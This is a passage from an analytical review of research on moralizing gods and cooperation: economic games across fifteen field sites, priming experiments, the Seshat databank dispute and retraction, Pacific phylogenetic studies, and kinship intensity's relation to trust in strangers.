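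The weak point is that players weren't randomly assigned their beliefs. At some sites, the most common belief score was the highest possible, so the comparison there depends on the minority who doubted that their god watches or punishes. These doubters may differ from their neighbours in ways the interviews didn't cover, such as how often they worship with other people. Another concern is that players answered the questions about their god after the games, so someone who had just kept more than her share might have preferred to think that her god doesn't punish.

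### How believers treated outsiders

In the other two rounds, one of the cups belonged to someone of a different religion in a distant village. Lang and colleagues expected that belief in a punishing god would not make players more generous to this person. They reasoned that cooperating with other religious groups is risky, because those groups may have different rules or may not apply them to outsiders. The researchers chose groups that had no direct conflict with the players' own.

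In the random allocation game, the belief had no reliable effect when players could favour themselves over an outsider. Lang and colleagues read this as a sign that the god's protection covers only fellow believers, but the result doesn't show that people treated outsiders and distant believers differently. The estimate comes from only 261 people, compared with 602 for the same game with a distant believer. Its interval, 0.79 to 1.49, includes both 1, which would mean no effect, and 1.26, the estimate for distant believers.

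The dictator game results point the other way. Players who believed in a watching, punishing god gave outsiders about 1.2 more coins out of 10 than other players did, nearly the same increase as for distant believers. This estimate is shaky because it was statistically significant only after adjusting for how close and similar players felt to the outsiders. When players had to divide coins between a distant believer and an outsider and could keep none themselves, those who believed in such a god gave the outsider slightly less in both games, but the uncertainty intervals easily include zero.

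Combining the sites may hide opposite patterns. At Christian sites, belief in a punishing god tended to go with giving more to outsiders, and elsewhere with giving less. Lang and colleagues suggest that a religion that seeks converts has a reason to treat outsiders well. They rightly treat this as tentative, because the sample was small and Christianity was the only converting religion they examined in this way. The theory could also fit either result if researchers explain greater generosity to outsiders as recruitment and less generosity as protection of the group. To test it properly, they would need to say in advance which religions seek converts and which groups are in conflict.

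### Reminding people of God

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to believe in a god, but they can remind randomly chosen believers of their god, a technique called priming. An implicit prime is a hidden reminder, such as religious words in a word puzzle, and an explicit prime openly brings religion to mind. If belief makes people generous, believers should give more after a reminder.

The best-known experiment is *God Is Watching You* (Shariff and Norenzayan, 2007), which reported that people gave more in an anonymous economic game after thinking about God. FORRT's online record of attempts to repeat the experiment, also titled *God Is Watching You*, lists two, from 2015 and 2017, and both failed. The 2017 attempt used Japanese students, who might have been thinking of a different sort of god or of none, but the 2015 attempt was preregistered, meaning that the researchers published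 their plan before they collected the data.

Billingsley, Gomes and McCullough (2018), in *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers*, ran two further experiments. Implicit religious reminders did not increase giving, even among religious people. Explicit reminders produced a small but reliable increase, only among religious people, as we would expect if people must notice the reminder and believe in the god for it to work. But neither experiment found that reminders had a stronger effect on people who saw God as punishing, which the fear-of-punishment explanation would predict. When Billingsley and colleagues combined the relevant studies, the average effect of implicit reminders on giving was small and not distinguishable from zero.

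The wider literature is inconclusive. Journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, and when researchers corrected for this in a set of priming studies, the effect disappeared with one statistical method but remained with another.

Even when a prime changes people's behaviour, it is unclear why. The word "God" may make them feel watched, or it may just remind them of being good, as the word "charity" might. McKay and Whitehouse (2014), in *Religion and Morality*, discuss an experiment in which religious words strongly increased people's willingness to pay to punish unfair offers, but only among those who had donated to a religious organisation. They point out that the experiment could not separate the two explanations. Some researchers have also proposed that thoughts of God make people kinder to other groups, while thoughts of religion as a community make them more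 hostile. Ramsay, Tong and colleagues, in *A Puzzle Unsolved*, looked for this difference in people's attitudes and did not find it.

Lang and colleagues tested priming outside the laboratory. To remind some people of a moralizing god, they had them play inside a temple, beside a religious object, or on a cloth printed with a religious image, depending on the site. Others were reminded of a local god or the police, or had no reminder. People reminded of the moralizing god treated distant believers no better than people with no reminder did. But when the choice was between keeping coins and giving them to a distant believer, they gave 0.63 more coins out of 10 than people reminded of a local god.

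Lang and colleagues suggest that people without a reminder were already dividing the money almost equally, which left little room for improvement. That is reasonable, and even the comparison group had a reminder of sorts, because the labels on the cups mentioned religion. But this explanation also means that the difference arose partly because thoughts of local spirits made people favour themselves, not because thoughts of a moralizing god made them generous. With outsiders, the reminders had an effect the team hadn't predicted. In the random allocation game, the odds of giving an outsider a coin were 9 percent lower for people with no reminder than for people reminded of the moralizing god.

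Experiments may be more likely to find an effect when they use a punishment people already fear, in a situation where it applies. *Gods are watching and so what?* (Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Townsend and colleagues with the Ik of Uganda. People reminded of possible supernatural punishment gave more money to a needy, anonymous member of their community. But Ge and colleagues found no clear link between belief in supernatural punishment and donations to other communities, in a study whose title attributes giving to reputation instead.

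### Does it matter what the god cares about?

If people are fair because they believe a moralizing god minds unfairness, those who think he minds it more should be fairer. Bendixen and colleagues tested this in a preregistered analysis of the games at the fifteen sites, with a little over 1,000 people in each comparison. They looked only at how people treated distant believers.

The researchers measured moral concern by free-listing, in which people name whatever comes to mind on a topic. Players listed what angers their god, and coders marked each answer as moral if it meant helping or harming other people. A man who answered "stealing, lying, missing prayers and eating forbidden food" would score 0.5, because half of his answers were moral. Free-listing avoids suggesting an answer, as asking whether God minds theft might.

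People with more moral lists were not reliably fairer. In the random allocation game between themselves and a distant believer, players at four sites (the Hadza, Huatasani in Peru, Mauritius and Yasawa in Fiji) were about 5 percentage points more likely to give the other person a coin if their lists were entirely moral than if they contained nothing moral. But the intervals at those sites included little or no effect, and the estimates at other sites were near zero or slightly negative. In the dictator game, Hadza with moral lists seemed more likely to give nothing. The overall conclusion stayed the same when Bendixen and colleagues counted only answers about sharing and exchange, which are closer to the games than murder is, and when they used a standard set of questions about theft, lying and murder.

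This need not contradict the result from Lang and colleagues, who used the same players, because the two teams measured different beliefs. Lang and colleagues asked whether the god watches and punishes, while Bendixen and colleagues asked what makes him angry. A man who lists only missed prayers as angering his god may still be quite sure that the god sees him put a coin in the wrong cup. Bendixen and colleagues also found that belief in a punishing god, and especially in a god who knows a lot, generally went with fairer play.

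The researchers' choice of gods also helps explain the result. They picked each god because local people thought he cared about how people treat one another. In the earlier example, the chance that the god minds cheating is one of several that are multiplied to give the expected loss, and raising it from 0 to 50 percent raises that loss from nothing to 2 points. If nearly all players already think that the god minds cheating, differences in their lists may reflect only what came to mind first. A fairer test would compare a god whom people believe cares about human conduct with one they believe is indifferent to it, where they consider both equally watchful and equally able to punish.

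The example also implies that a god's moral concern should matter most to people who think the god watches and punishes. Bendixen and colleagues looked for this combined effect and found no good evidence of it, but they warned that their sample was probably too small to detect it, so moral concern may still be necessary. Among gods who all have some moral concern, belief that they watch and punish predicts how people treat distant believers, but the amount of moral concern does not.

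The kind of game may also matter. The random allocation game has an explicit rule about where each coin goes, so belief in a god who dislikes any rule-breaking could keep people honest. The dictator game has no such rule, so if fear of the god makes people give more, they must think he wants them to share, or at least that he dislikes greed. The dictator game results of Lang and colleagues are therefore hard to explain by belief in a god who cares only about obedience.

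### Spirits with morals

Researchers have often assumed that only the world religions have gods who care about morality, and that the spirits of small societies care mainly about offerings and taboos. To test this, Purzycki and colleagues asked people at the fifteen sites how important it was to each god to punish liars, thieves and murderers, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (the most important thing). The team also asked about the local gods, though it had chosen them for being less concerned with morals, less punishing or less knowledgeable.

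The estimated chance that someone would credit a local god with at least some moral concern was 63 percent (90 percent interval: 52 to 75). The local gods varied widely across these six sites.

| Site | Moralizing god | Answers above 0 (%) | Local god | Answers above 0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyva, Siberia | Buddha Burgan | 90 | Spirit-masters | 92 |
| Mysore, India | Shiva | 85 | Chamundeshwari | 86 |
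| Inland Tanna, Vanuatu | Kalpapan | 86 | Garden spirit | 83 |
| Turkana, Kenya | Christian god (Akuj) | 100 | Ancestor spirits | 36 |
| Yasawa, Fiji | Christian god | 98 | Ancestor spirits | 31 |
| Sursurunga, Papua New Guinea | Christian god | 95 | Forest spirit | 21 |

Purzycki and colleagues call the tendency to credit gods with moral concern a "moralization bias". They explain it by suggesting that people think about gods much as they think about other people, whom they expect to mind lying and theft. Where local spirits scored low on moral concern, Christians often regarded them as harmful or as rivals of the Christian god. The church may have taught people to think badly of their ancestors, or people may already have feared spirits that enjoy wrongdoing.

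Whether 63 percent is high depends on what one compares it with. It is above the 50 percent we would expect if people were equally likely to say that the god had some concern or none. But it is below the 80 percent we would expect if people didn't understand the question and picked a point at random, since four of the five points on the scale are above 0. Purzycki and colleagues see no sign of random answers, and they caution against relying on either threshold. Asking the question may also prompt the answer. When Tyvans list freely what their spirit-masters care about, they mostly mention rituals and looking after the land. When asked directly whether a spirit knows and cares if they hurt someone, they tend to say yes, but it is hard to know whether they believed this before the researcher asked.

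*Morality and the Gods* (Purzycki 2025) argues that religion and morality are linked in most parts of the world, though in very different forms, and that the history of the social sciences has shaped much of what researchers think they know about the link. The argument weakens the contrast between moralizing gods and other gods, but it doesn't show that local spirits make people fair to strangers. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer has argued that gods with moral interests are simply easier to remember and pass on, in which case people everywhere might believe in them without behaving any better. Purzycki and colleagues admit that this possibility is difficult to separate from a real effect on cooperation.

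Whom a spirit protects may matter more than whether it cares about morality. In an experiment by McNamara and Henrich that Purzycki and colleagues describe, people in Yasawa who saw traditional images became more biased toward their own community if they believed that their ancestors punish people. Fear of punishment seems to have affected their behavior, but to the disadvantage of distant strangers. Lang and colleagues likewise point out that local gods often belong to one place and take little interest in people elsewhere. A god worshipped in many villages gives believers in one village a reason to be fair to believers in another.

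Anthropologists long described the Hadza, who traditionally lived by foraging in small camps, as having little religion. Yet of 57 Hadza who said they believed in a god called Haine, 30 listed immoral acts among the things that anger him, so about half thought of a god who cares how people treat one another. In a smaller group of 40, contact with missionaries did not reliably predict such answers, though missionaries may still have shaped these beliefs in earlier generations. The lists also leave out people who did not believe in Haine.

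## Whether moralizing gods came before large societies

Many Hadza believe in a moralizing god but live in small camps, so such a belief is not enough to make a society large. Large societies may still have needed the belief, or at least benefited from it. This is the Big Gods hypothesis, which the psychologist Ara Norenzayan set out in his 2013 book *Big Gods*. His Big Gods are "powerful, omniscient, interventionist deities concerned with regulating the moral behavior of humans", as quoted in *Which Comes First, Big Cities or Big Gods?* (Nautilus, 2015).

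*Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the argument that people imagine gods and spirits easily because of ordinary habits of thought, such as seeing purposes in nature. According to this argument, groups that believed in gods who watched and punished people then cooperated on a larger scale and outgrew other groups, and their beliefs spread as part of organized religions.

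The hypothesis comes in several versions, and a rival explanation denies that either gods or size caused the other.

| Version | Claim | Expected order of events |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Societies could not grow large without moralizing gods | Belief appears first and growth follows |
| Sustaining | Moralizing gods helped large societies last or grow further | Belief may appear after the first growth, but societies that have it then do better |
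| Coevolution | Belief and size encouraged each other | Each makes a later rise in the other more likely |
| Common cause (the rival) | Something else, such as war, produced both | Either may come first, and neither predicts the other once the cause is taken into account |

In *Big Gods and big science* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues find something close to the strong version in Norenzayan's book and the sustaining version in a 2016 article he wrote with Henrich and others. The late arrival of moralizing gods would refute only the strong version, because a god who arrived after a kingdom had formed could still have helped to hold it together.

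### The Seshat databank

Seshat is a databank in which researchers record, century by century, what historians and archaeologists know about past societies. In 2019 a team led by the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse used its data on 414 societies in 30 regions for a paper in *Nature*, "Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history". The team combined 51 measures, including population, territory and levels of government, into a score for social complexity from 0 to 1. They counted a society as having moralizing gods if its people believed in a creator god who upheld human morality, or in other supernatural beings or forces that punished unfairness, failure to return favours or disloyalty to the group.

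In the twelve regions with enough data to compare, social complexity rose about five times as fast before the first recorded moralizing god as after. These gods usually appeared only after societies had reached about a million people. In the press release *Complex Societies Gave Birth to Big Gods* (Complexity Science Hub), Whitehouse said of the idea that moralizing gods came first, "To our surprise, our data strongly contradict this hypothesis."

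### What the blanks in the record can do

The result depended on how the team handled missing data about a society's beliefs. In *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues examined the analysis's 801 entries on moralizing gods. The databank listed moralizing gods as unknown in 490 entries (61 percent), present in 299 and absent in only 12. The team's code had changed every "unknown" to "absent", which the team's paper did not mention. Most of the unknown entries came from small societies. Of the 390 entries with a complexity score below 0.4, only 8 had any information about moralizing gods.

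An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose one region has entries for ten centuries, each rating the region's complexity from 0 to 100. Writing arrives in the seventh century, and the first texts mention a god who punishes cheats.

| Century | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 25 | 40 | 60 | 65 | 68 | 70 |
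| Evidence of belief | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Unknowns coded as absent | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If the six unknowns are coded as "absent", belief in a moralizing god begins in century 7. Complexity rose by 50 points in the six centuries before (8.3 points a century) and by 10 points in the three centuries after (3.3 a century), so the god seems to have come after most of the growth. But the evidence shows only that belief began in century 7 or earlier, and an earlier start reverses the result.

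| Century in which belief began | Rise per century before | Rise per century after |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 8.7 |

Dating the arrival of moralizing gods a single century earlier is enough to change the result, because growth was steepest just before the first texts. The real data also showed this pattern. Complexity rose by an average of 39 percent in the century before moralizing gods first appeared, compared with about 7 percent per century over the previous 700 years. When Beheim and colleagues moved each first appearance one century earlier, complexity rose almost twice as fast after the gods appeared as before.

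Beheim and colleagues call the underlying problem forward bias, meaning that beliefs are first recorded after people already hold them. For a belief to enter the data, someone has to write it down, the text has to survive, and a researcher has to find it and enter it correctly. A delay at any of these steps makes the belief look younger. The 2019 data, for example, date moralizing gods in Hawaii to the arrival of Europeans, who described them. The bias affects measures of social complexity less because buildings and coins can be evidence of it without any writing.

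The lack of a record could still be weak evidence that people lacked the belief. Suppose that half of 200 small societies had moralizing gods, and that a usable record survives for 20 percent of those that had them and 5 percent of those that didn't. Then 80 societies with such gods and 95 without them leave no record. The chance that a society without a record had moralizing gods is therefore 80 in 175, or 46 percent, only slightly below the original 50. Coding a society without a record as "absent" is justified only if belief always leaves a record.

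### Conquest, and how large the error would have to be

Savage (2019), a co-author of the paper, defended it in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*. He argued that in six of the twelve regions, conquest or contact with complex neighbours had brought moralizing gods, so moving their date back made no sense. His example was Buddhism, which did not exist in Japan a century before it arrived from the mainland. But people in Japan could have believed in other moralizing gods or spirits before then.

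Conquest also distorted the original comparison. In the databank, the Deccan region of India had 20,000 people in 400 BCE, 18 million a century later, and 20,000 again a century after that. An empire had ruled the region in between, and the coders had given the Deccan the whole empire's population, complexity and gods. The analysis then counted the jump as growth before moralizing gods and the fall as change after them. When Beheim and colleagues left out the three regions where this had happened, complexity still rose twice as fast before moralizing gods as after, down from five times as fast.

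For the six regions where the gods had not come from outside, Savage calculated how wrong the dates would have to be to reverse the order of growth rates. An error of 100 years would reverse it in none of them, 200 years in one, 300 years in two, and three would need an error of at least 500 years. Beheim and colleagues analysed the six regions together and reported that moving the dates by a century had much the same effect as for all twelve. Savage looked at each region separately, so large changes in a few regions could explain the difference.

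Beheim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to only the known entries and estimated that belief in moralizing gods began about 958 years before its first record, nearly twice the 500 years that Savage considered an extremely large error. Their estimate is shaky too, because 299 of the 311 known entries record belief and only 12 record its absence, so the model had very little information about societies without moralizing gods. The reanalysis is much better evidence that the 2019 data could not establish the order than that the gods came first.

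### The retraction and the corrected analysis

Beheim's group posted its critique in May 2019, and *Nature* accepted it 21 months later. Whitehouse's team then retracted the paper in July 2021. In the notice, reproduced by Retraction Watch, they agreed that they should have marked the gods as "absent" or "inferred absent" where they had reason to, instead of marking them "unknown" and converting the unknowns later. They also wrote that their original conclusions were "still strongly supported".

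A corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2021), used an expanded databank and again found that the largest increases in social complexity came before moralizing gods. It also found that these gods did not contribute to later increases in complexity.

The new data depend on a rule for inferring absence. If good evidence shows that a religion lacked some feature at a certain date, the coders assume that earlier people in the region lacked it too, unless there are signs of rapid change such as conquest or migration. In the Paris Basin, for example, they inferred that morality between people was not the main concern of religion from 3200 to 27 BCE, because it was not the main concern of any known pre-Christian polytheism in Europe. For the same period, they inferred that people believed in supernatural punishment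 for individual wrongdoers, because old oath formulas in many Indo-European languages call down punishment on oath-breakers.

This is an improvement because each inference now comes with a written reason, and entries stay "unknown" where the evidence is too thin, as for the Mande people of the Inland Niger Delta. The coders also now record some moralizing punishment in Hawaii from about 1000 CE, centuries before Europeans arrived. But the rule assumes that societies rarely lose such beliefs. Turchin and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that losses are rare in their data, though the rule itself helps to make them rare. If a people once feared a moralizing spirit but stopped before anyone described their religion, coders following the rule would record neither the belief nor its loss.

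### War as a cause of both

Turchin and colleagues used the new data to look for what made religions moralizing. They scored each religion on seven features, including whether morality between people was its main concern, whether punishment was predictable, whether it fell only on the culprit, and whether it applied to rulers. A religion with all seven scored 1, and each missing feature halved the score.

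Nineteen regions passed the level of complexity typical of a society of 200,000 people. Religion there shifted from a low score to a high one about 300 years later, on average. Egypt changed first, nearly 2,000 years before Mesopotamia and northern India, which changed in the middle of the first millennium BCE.

The team then tested whether conditions in one century predicted religion in the next. Cavalry, advanced weapons and armour, productive farming and herding all predicted more moralizing religion, while social complexity did not. War and farming also predicted greater complexity, but moralizing religion did not. These results support the common-cause explanation. Turchin and colleagues suggest that mounted archers from the steppe, from about 1000 BCE, forced farming societies to raise bigger armies or disappear, and that the most cohesive societies were more likely to survive.

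However, if moralizing religion helped societies hold together and survive, it should also have helped them stay large, which is the sustaining version of the Big Gods hypothesis. Turchin and colleagues write in their 2022 article that it makes sense for both cavalry and moralizing religion to have contributed to further increases in complexity, but they found no such contribution from religion in their regression. They also concede that there is little direct evidence that war spreads moralizing beliefs, and that some other process closely related to war may be the true cause.

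The 300-year delay also depends on what counts as a moralizing religion. On average, at least one of the seven features appeared about 1,000 years before morality became a religion's main concern (the median was 450 years). People in many regions may therefore have had some belief in moral punishment before their societies grew large. This weaker belief did not predict later complexity either, which counts against the strong version, provided the dates are right.

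### Why the critics were not satisfied

Lightner, Bendixen and Purzycki (2022), in *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, replied that the question remains unresolved. They argued that problems at every stage, from producing the data to reporting the results, made the hypothesis impossible to test. According to Turchin and colleagues, Lightner and colleagues objected that "inferred absent" had merely replaced most of the missing values, and that data alone cannot show the direction of causation.

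Turchin and colleagues answered that the critics had overlooked 210 pages of historical narratives supporting the codes. They also argued that dates can help test causal claims, because the theory that gods caused complexity is wrong if complexity came first. This holds if the dates are accurate. But if evidence of belief usually survives from a later period than evidence of complexity, belief will seem to have begun later even where the two began together. Comparing each century with the next cannot correct that error in the dates.

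In the reply, the team's experts could assess moralizing punishment in 27 religions that grew up within one culture instead of starting with a founder or revelation. They found none in nine, a limited amount in 16 and a high level in two, so 18 had at least some. The two sides now disagree less about whether such religions could include moral punishment than about how much it mattered and when it began.

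The exchange continued in 2024, when Larson, Whitehouse and colleagues answered three more critiques of the 2019 paper in *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward*. They stressed that they had set out to test whether moralizing gods played a decisive role in the development of complex societies, and had not found good support for that claim.

### Family trees of Pacific cultures

Researchers can also infer the order without dated texts. In *Broad supernatural punishment but not moralizing high gods precede the evolution of political complexity* (2015), Watts, Greenhill and colleagues studied 96 Austronesian cultures, from Madagascar to Easter Island, whose languages descend from a common ancestor in Taiwan. Because related languages form a family tree, researchers can work backwards from the cultures at the tips of its branches to infer what earlier ones were like.

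Suppose two closely related cultures both believe in punishing spirits, but only one has powerful chiefs, and their more distant relatives have neither. The simplest history is that the belief began in the two cultures' common ancestor and the chiefs came later in one branch. The study used a statistical model to weigh many such possible histories and estimate how often cultures gained or lost each trait.

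The team compared two kinds of belief. Moralizing high gods are creator gods who watch and punish immoral behaviour. Broad supernatural punishment also includes punishment by ancestors, local spirits and impersonal forces. *Complex Societies Evolved without Belief in All-Powerful Deity* (Scientific American, 2015) reports that 6 cultures had moralizing high gods, 37 had broad supernatural punishment, and 22 were politically complex, which roughly meant having several levels of chiefs.

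*Pulotu* (Watts, Sheehan and colleagues, 2015), which describes the database behind the study, reports that complex cultures gained high gods at a higher rate than simple ones did. It reports no support for the idea that cultures with high gods became complex at a higher rate than others, as we would expect if such gods had helped to build complex societies. Belief in broad supernatural punishment, however, tended to come before political complexity and seemed to encourage it.

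The study avoids much of the trouble with Seshat's blanks. Its sources describe traditional religions in detail, mostly from before Christianity or Islam had much influence, and coders marked an answer as missing when they could not agree on it. But six cultures are very few for estimating how people gained and lost high gods. Most of the six are in Southeast Asia, and the team suggests that the idea spread between complex societies through cultural exchange. Such borrowing is a problem for a method that relies on descent. *Hunter-Gatherers and the Origins of Religion* (2016) found that belief in high gods fitted a family tree of hunter-gatherer societies very poorly, as we would expect if people readily borrow or abandon such gods. However, another study found that high gods changed fairly slowly in Austronesian and Bantu societies.

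The claim that belief in broad supernatural punishment encouraged complexity depends heavily on the histories the model reconstructed, because the belief was only slightly more common in complex cultures. Beheim and colleagues report that 27 of the 74 less complex cultures had it, or 36 percent. Since 37 cultures had it in all, 10 of the 22 complex ones did, or 45 percent. More than half of the complex cultures had no recorded belief of this kind, so the belief does not seem to have been necessary for a society to develop several levels of chiefs.

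Norenzayan replied that he had never meant the hypothesis to hold everywhere, and that big gods unsurprisingly played no central part in these societies because none had grown into a state. He regards local punishing spirits as precursors of big gods. Limiting the theory in this way is reasonable, but it gives up much of the strong version. If ancestors and local spirits were enough for societies to begin growing, big gods could have mattered only for the later growth from chiefdoms to states and empires, which the Pacific evidence cannot test.

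### Evidence that could settle the order

The most useful addition would be well-supported cases in which people did not believe in moralizing gods. In the 2019 data for the twelve main regions, only one entry, from China's Middle Yellow River Valley, recorded that such gods were known to be absent before they were first known to be present, and other historians dispute it. Early descriptions of small societies could provide more cases, but only if the observer took their religion seriously. For example, one source for the view that the Abipón of Paraguay had no high god is a missionary who thought they were not intelligent enough to reason about a creator.

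Researchers also need evidence of belief that does not depend on a society's own writing. To reach further back, they can compare oath formulas across related languages, as the Seshat team did for Europe, or use language family trees. What a tree implies about politics is easier to check than what it implies about religion, because a belief such as a village's fear of its ancestors may leave no physical remains. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* (2021) describes how archaeologists' finds of small settlements agree with the simple political organization that a language tree implies for the early speakers of Oceanic languages.

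A broader definition of morality would also help. The 2019 measure counted punishment for unfairness, disloyalty and failure to return favours, but left out murder and theft. Yet murder was the earliest divine concern that Beheim and colleagues could identify in Mesopotamia. It appears in the laws of Ur-Nammu, from about 2100 BCE. Researchers should also record whether each god protected strangers or only relatives and neighbours.

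To test the sustaining version, researchers could compare states of similar size, wealth and military strength, some with moralizing religions and some without, and see which lasted longer. This test would depend much less on when moralizing gods first appeared, and most of its evidence would come from periods with better records.

Any of these tests would be more convincing with data collected by a separate team. According to *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical and data-based research on history, six of eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity draw on Seshat. If they share its gaps and coding rules, their agreement is weaker support than agreement among six independent studies. In a new databank, the people who judge a society's beliefs should not know its size, so that they cannot fill gaps in the record with what either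 theory predicts.

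## Kinship intensity and trust in strangers

Markets and religion have each been proposed as a reason people treat strangers fairly, while strong kinship ties have been proposed as an obstacle. If a woman's relatives find her a husband, give her work and look after her when she is ill, she has little need of strangers, and her relatives may resent what she spends on outsiders. According to the kinship account, people came to trust strangers more where ties between relatives were weak.

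### What the term means

Kinship intensity is the extent to which clans, cousin marriage, extended households and other dense kin ties organize social life. Curtin, Barrett and colleagues explain it as the density of a network in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*. Suppose Ana and Ben are cousins who share thirty relatives and in-laws, all of whom know one another. If Ana cheats Ben, all thirty have a reason to raise it with her, whereas if the cousins had only one acquaintance in common, almost nobody else would care.

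Kinship intensity is distinct from family affection. A woman who lives 500 kilometres from her parents may love them as much as a woman who shares a courtyard with hers, but she can find a job and a husband without their help.

Kinship intensity is also distinct from genetic relatedness. A man may owe lifelong help to his wife's brother, even though they share no recent ancestor. When first cousins marry, their children's relatedness to one another rises only from 0.50 to about 0.53. The marriage has a larger effect on the kin network, because it joins two households that were already kin and brings in no new family.

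Collectivism means putting the group before the individual, whether the group is a family, a company or a nation. Enke (2023) points out in *Moral Boundaries* that the usual contrast with individualism may conflate how much people care about others in total with how quickly their concern falls with social distance. To measure only the second, researchers ask people to divide $100 between, say, a relative and a stranger, keeping nothing for themselves. Everyone gives away the full $100, so the split doesn't reflect how generous they are overall. Someone who splits the money evenly is a universalist, and someone who gives the relative $90 is a particularist.

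### Two villages and an index

Schulz and colleagues built their Kinship Intensity Index from the Ethnographic Atlas, a catalogue of how 1,291 populations lived before industrialization. The index has five components, and two invented villages might differ on them as follows.

| Component | Hillside | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Cousin-marriage preference | Parents hope their son will marry his uncle's daughter | Nobody may marry a cousin |
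| Polygamy | A man may have several wives | A man may have one wife |
| Co-resident extended families | Married sons stay in their father's compound | Couples set up their own homes |
| Clans | Everyone belongs to their father's clan | People count relatives on both sides, so even cousins have different sets of relatives |
| Marriage within the community | Each clan has its own quarter, and people marry fellow villagers | Relatives live scattered, and many people marry outsiders |

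The researchers measured how many standard deviations each of the five components was from the average, then took the mean. If Hillside were 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 standard deviations above average, its score would be 0.8.

An average can hide differences that matter to the theory. A village where people must marry outside their clan could get the same score as a village without clans where cousins marry, even though every wedding in the first village creates in-laws in another clan. Schulz and colleagues also used a simpler measure, the share of twentieth-century marriages between second cousins or closer relatives.

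### Why dense families might make people wary of strangers

The argument has four steps:

1. Dense kin groups secure cooperation among their own members, who depend on one another and know what the others are doing.
2. Children in such groups learn the loyalty and obedience to elders that bring success there.
3. Fairness to outsiders earns these children little when they grow up, and may anger their relatives.
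4. Where kin groups are weak, people must look for partners, employers and spouses among non-relatives, and they do better with rules that hold for anyone.

The third step depends on how often people deal with outsiders. Suppose someone in each village makes 100 deals a year, and a reputation for treating outsiders well earns an extra coin on each deal with an outsider. That reputation earns 5 coins in Hillside, where 95 of the deals are with kin, and 70 in Riverside, where 30 are with kin. If relatives who feel slighted withdraw help worth 20 coins, treating outsiders as well as kin leaves the Hillside villager 15 coins worse off and the Riverside villager 50 coins better off.

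The second step in the argument is that people act on habits formed in childhood as well as on such sums. Someone who moves from Hillside to Riverside should then change slowly, and she may pass some of her caution on to her children. If only the sums mattered, she would soon behave like everyone else in Riverside.

### Parking tickets, blood donations and dice

Diplomats at the United Nations in New York could once ignore parking tickets because they had immunity, and those from countries with more intensive kinship left more tickets unpaid. The diplomats all drove in the same city under the same rules, so their unpaid tickets show how well they followed a rule that benefits strangers when they faced no penalty for breaking it.

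This was one of 17 outcomes that Schulz and colleagues compared across countries. The table gives the correlations for six that concern strangers or favouritism.

| Outcome | Countries with data | Correlation with the index | Correlation with cousin marriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid parking tickets per diplomat | 149 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Voluntary blood donations per 1,000 people | 169 | −0.40 | −0.57 |
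| Trust in outsiders minus trust in insiders | 77 | −0.40 | −0.51 |
| Executives' reports of relatives in senior jobs | 117 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| High claims in a private dice game | 23 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| First contribution in a public goods game | 15 | −0.65 | −0.83 |

In the dice game, students rolled a die alone and received more money for reporting a higher number, except that a six earned nothing. If all the students were honest, they would report a three, four or five half the time, so a higher share means some of them lied.

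Two measures of kinship and 17 outcomes gave 34 correlations, of which 33 ran in the predicted direction and 29 were statistically significant. Chance would be very unlikely to produce this pattern in 34 independent tests, but these results amount to far fewer, because the two kinship measures overlap and so do the outcomes. For example, countries where executives hire their relatives also tend to be ones whose diplomats ignore parking tickets. The largest correlations also come from the smallest samples.

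Schulz and colleagues found that one standard deviation more kinship intensity went with a gap between trust in insiders and trust in outsiders that was wider by 0.40 standard deviations, after adjusting for four features of geography, including latitude and how well the land suits farming. Three other outcomes, which are not about strangers, also varied with kinship intensity. Embeddedness, a commitment to stable relationships and the existing order, was higher by 0.61 standard deviations, the importance people attach to tradition was higher by 0.23, and creativity was lower by 0.37.

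A wide gap could mean that people trust their neighbours more, that they trust strangers less, or both. Enke (2017), in *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, measured each kind of trust against a similar six-part index of "kinship tightness", which runs from 0 to 1. Compared with the loosest kinship, the tightest went with trust that was 0.74 standard deviations higher in neighbours, but 0.68 lower in people met for the first time, 0.81 lower in people of another religion and 1.19 lower in foreigners. Harder times alone would probably have lowered trust in everyone, including neighbours, so they don't explain this pattern well. Even for trust in foreigners, where the difference was largest, kinship tightness accounted for only 17 percent of the variation between countries.

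Enke's results agree closely with those of Schulz and colleagues, but they are not an independent confirmation. Both indexes draw on the Ethnographic Atlas, and both analyses use the same dice game, public goods game and two international surveys.

### Shared ancestry, old records and wealth

Neighbouring countries with a shared history are not fully separate cases. Schulz and colleagues therefore used a method that lets the unexplained part of each country's result resemble that of nearby or culturally related countries. They also compared countries within the same continent. The links generally held, though they say that one check, adjusting for land suited to irrigation, needs separate discussion.

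Another weakness is that the average observation in the Atlas dates from about 1900, while the surveys and games are recent. Family life in countries such as China and Japan has changed a great deal since then. Most of the index values are also estimates based on related peoples, because the researchers used the family trees of languages to extend the index from 1,291 populations to 7,651. Random errors of this kind would usually make a link look weaker than it is. The cousin-marriage figures are a useful check because they are only decades older than the surveys, and they give similar results.

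Wealth and government are harder to rule out as explanations. Modern wealth cannot have caused family customs that ethnographers recorded before industrialization, but those customs may have slowed economic growth, and poverty may then have made people less trusting. Weak states may cause both strong kinship ties and distrust, because a farmer whose land no court protects needs a clan to defend it and has good reason to fear strangers.

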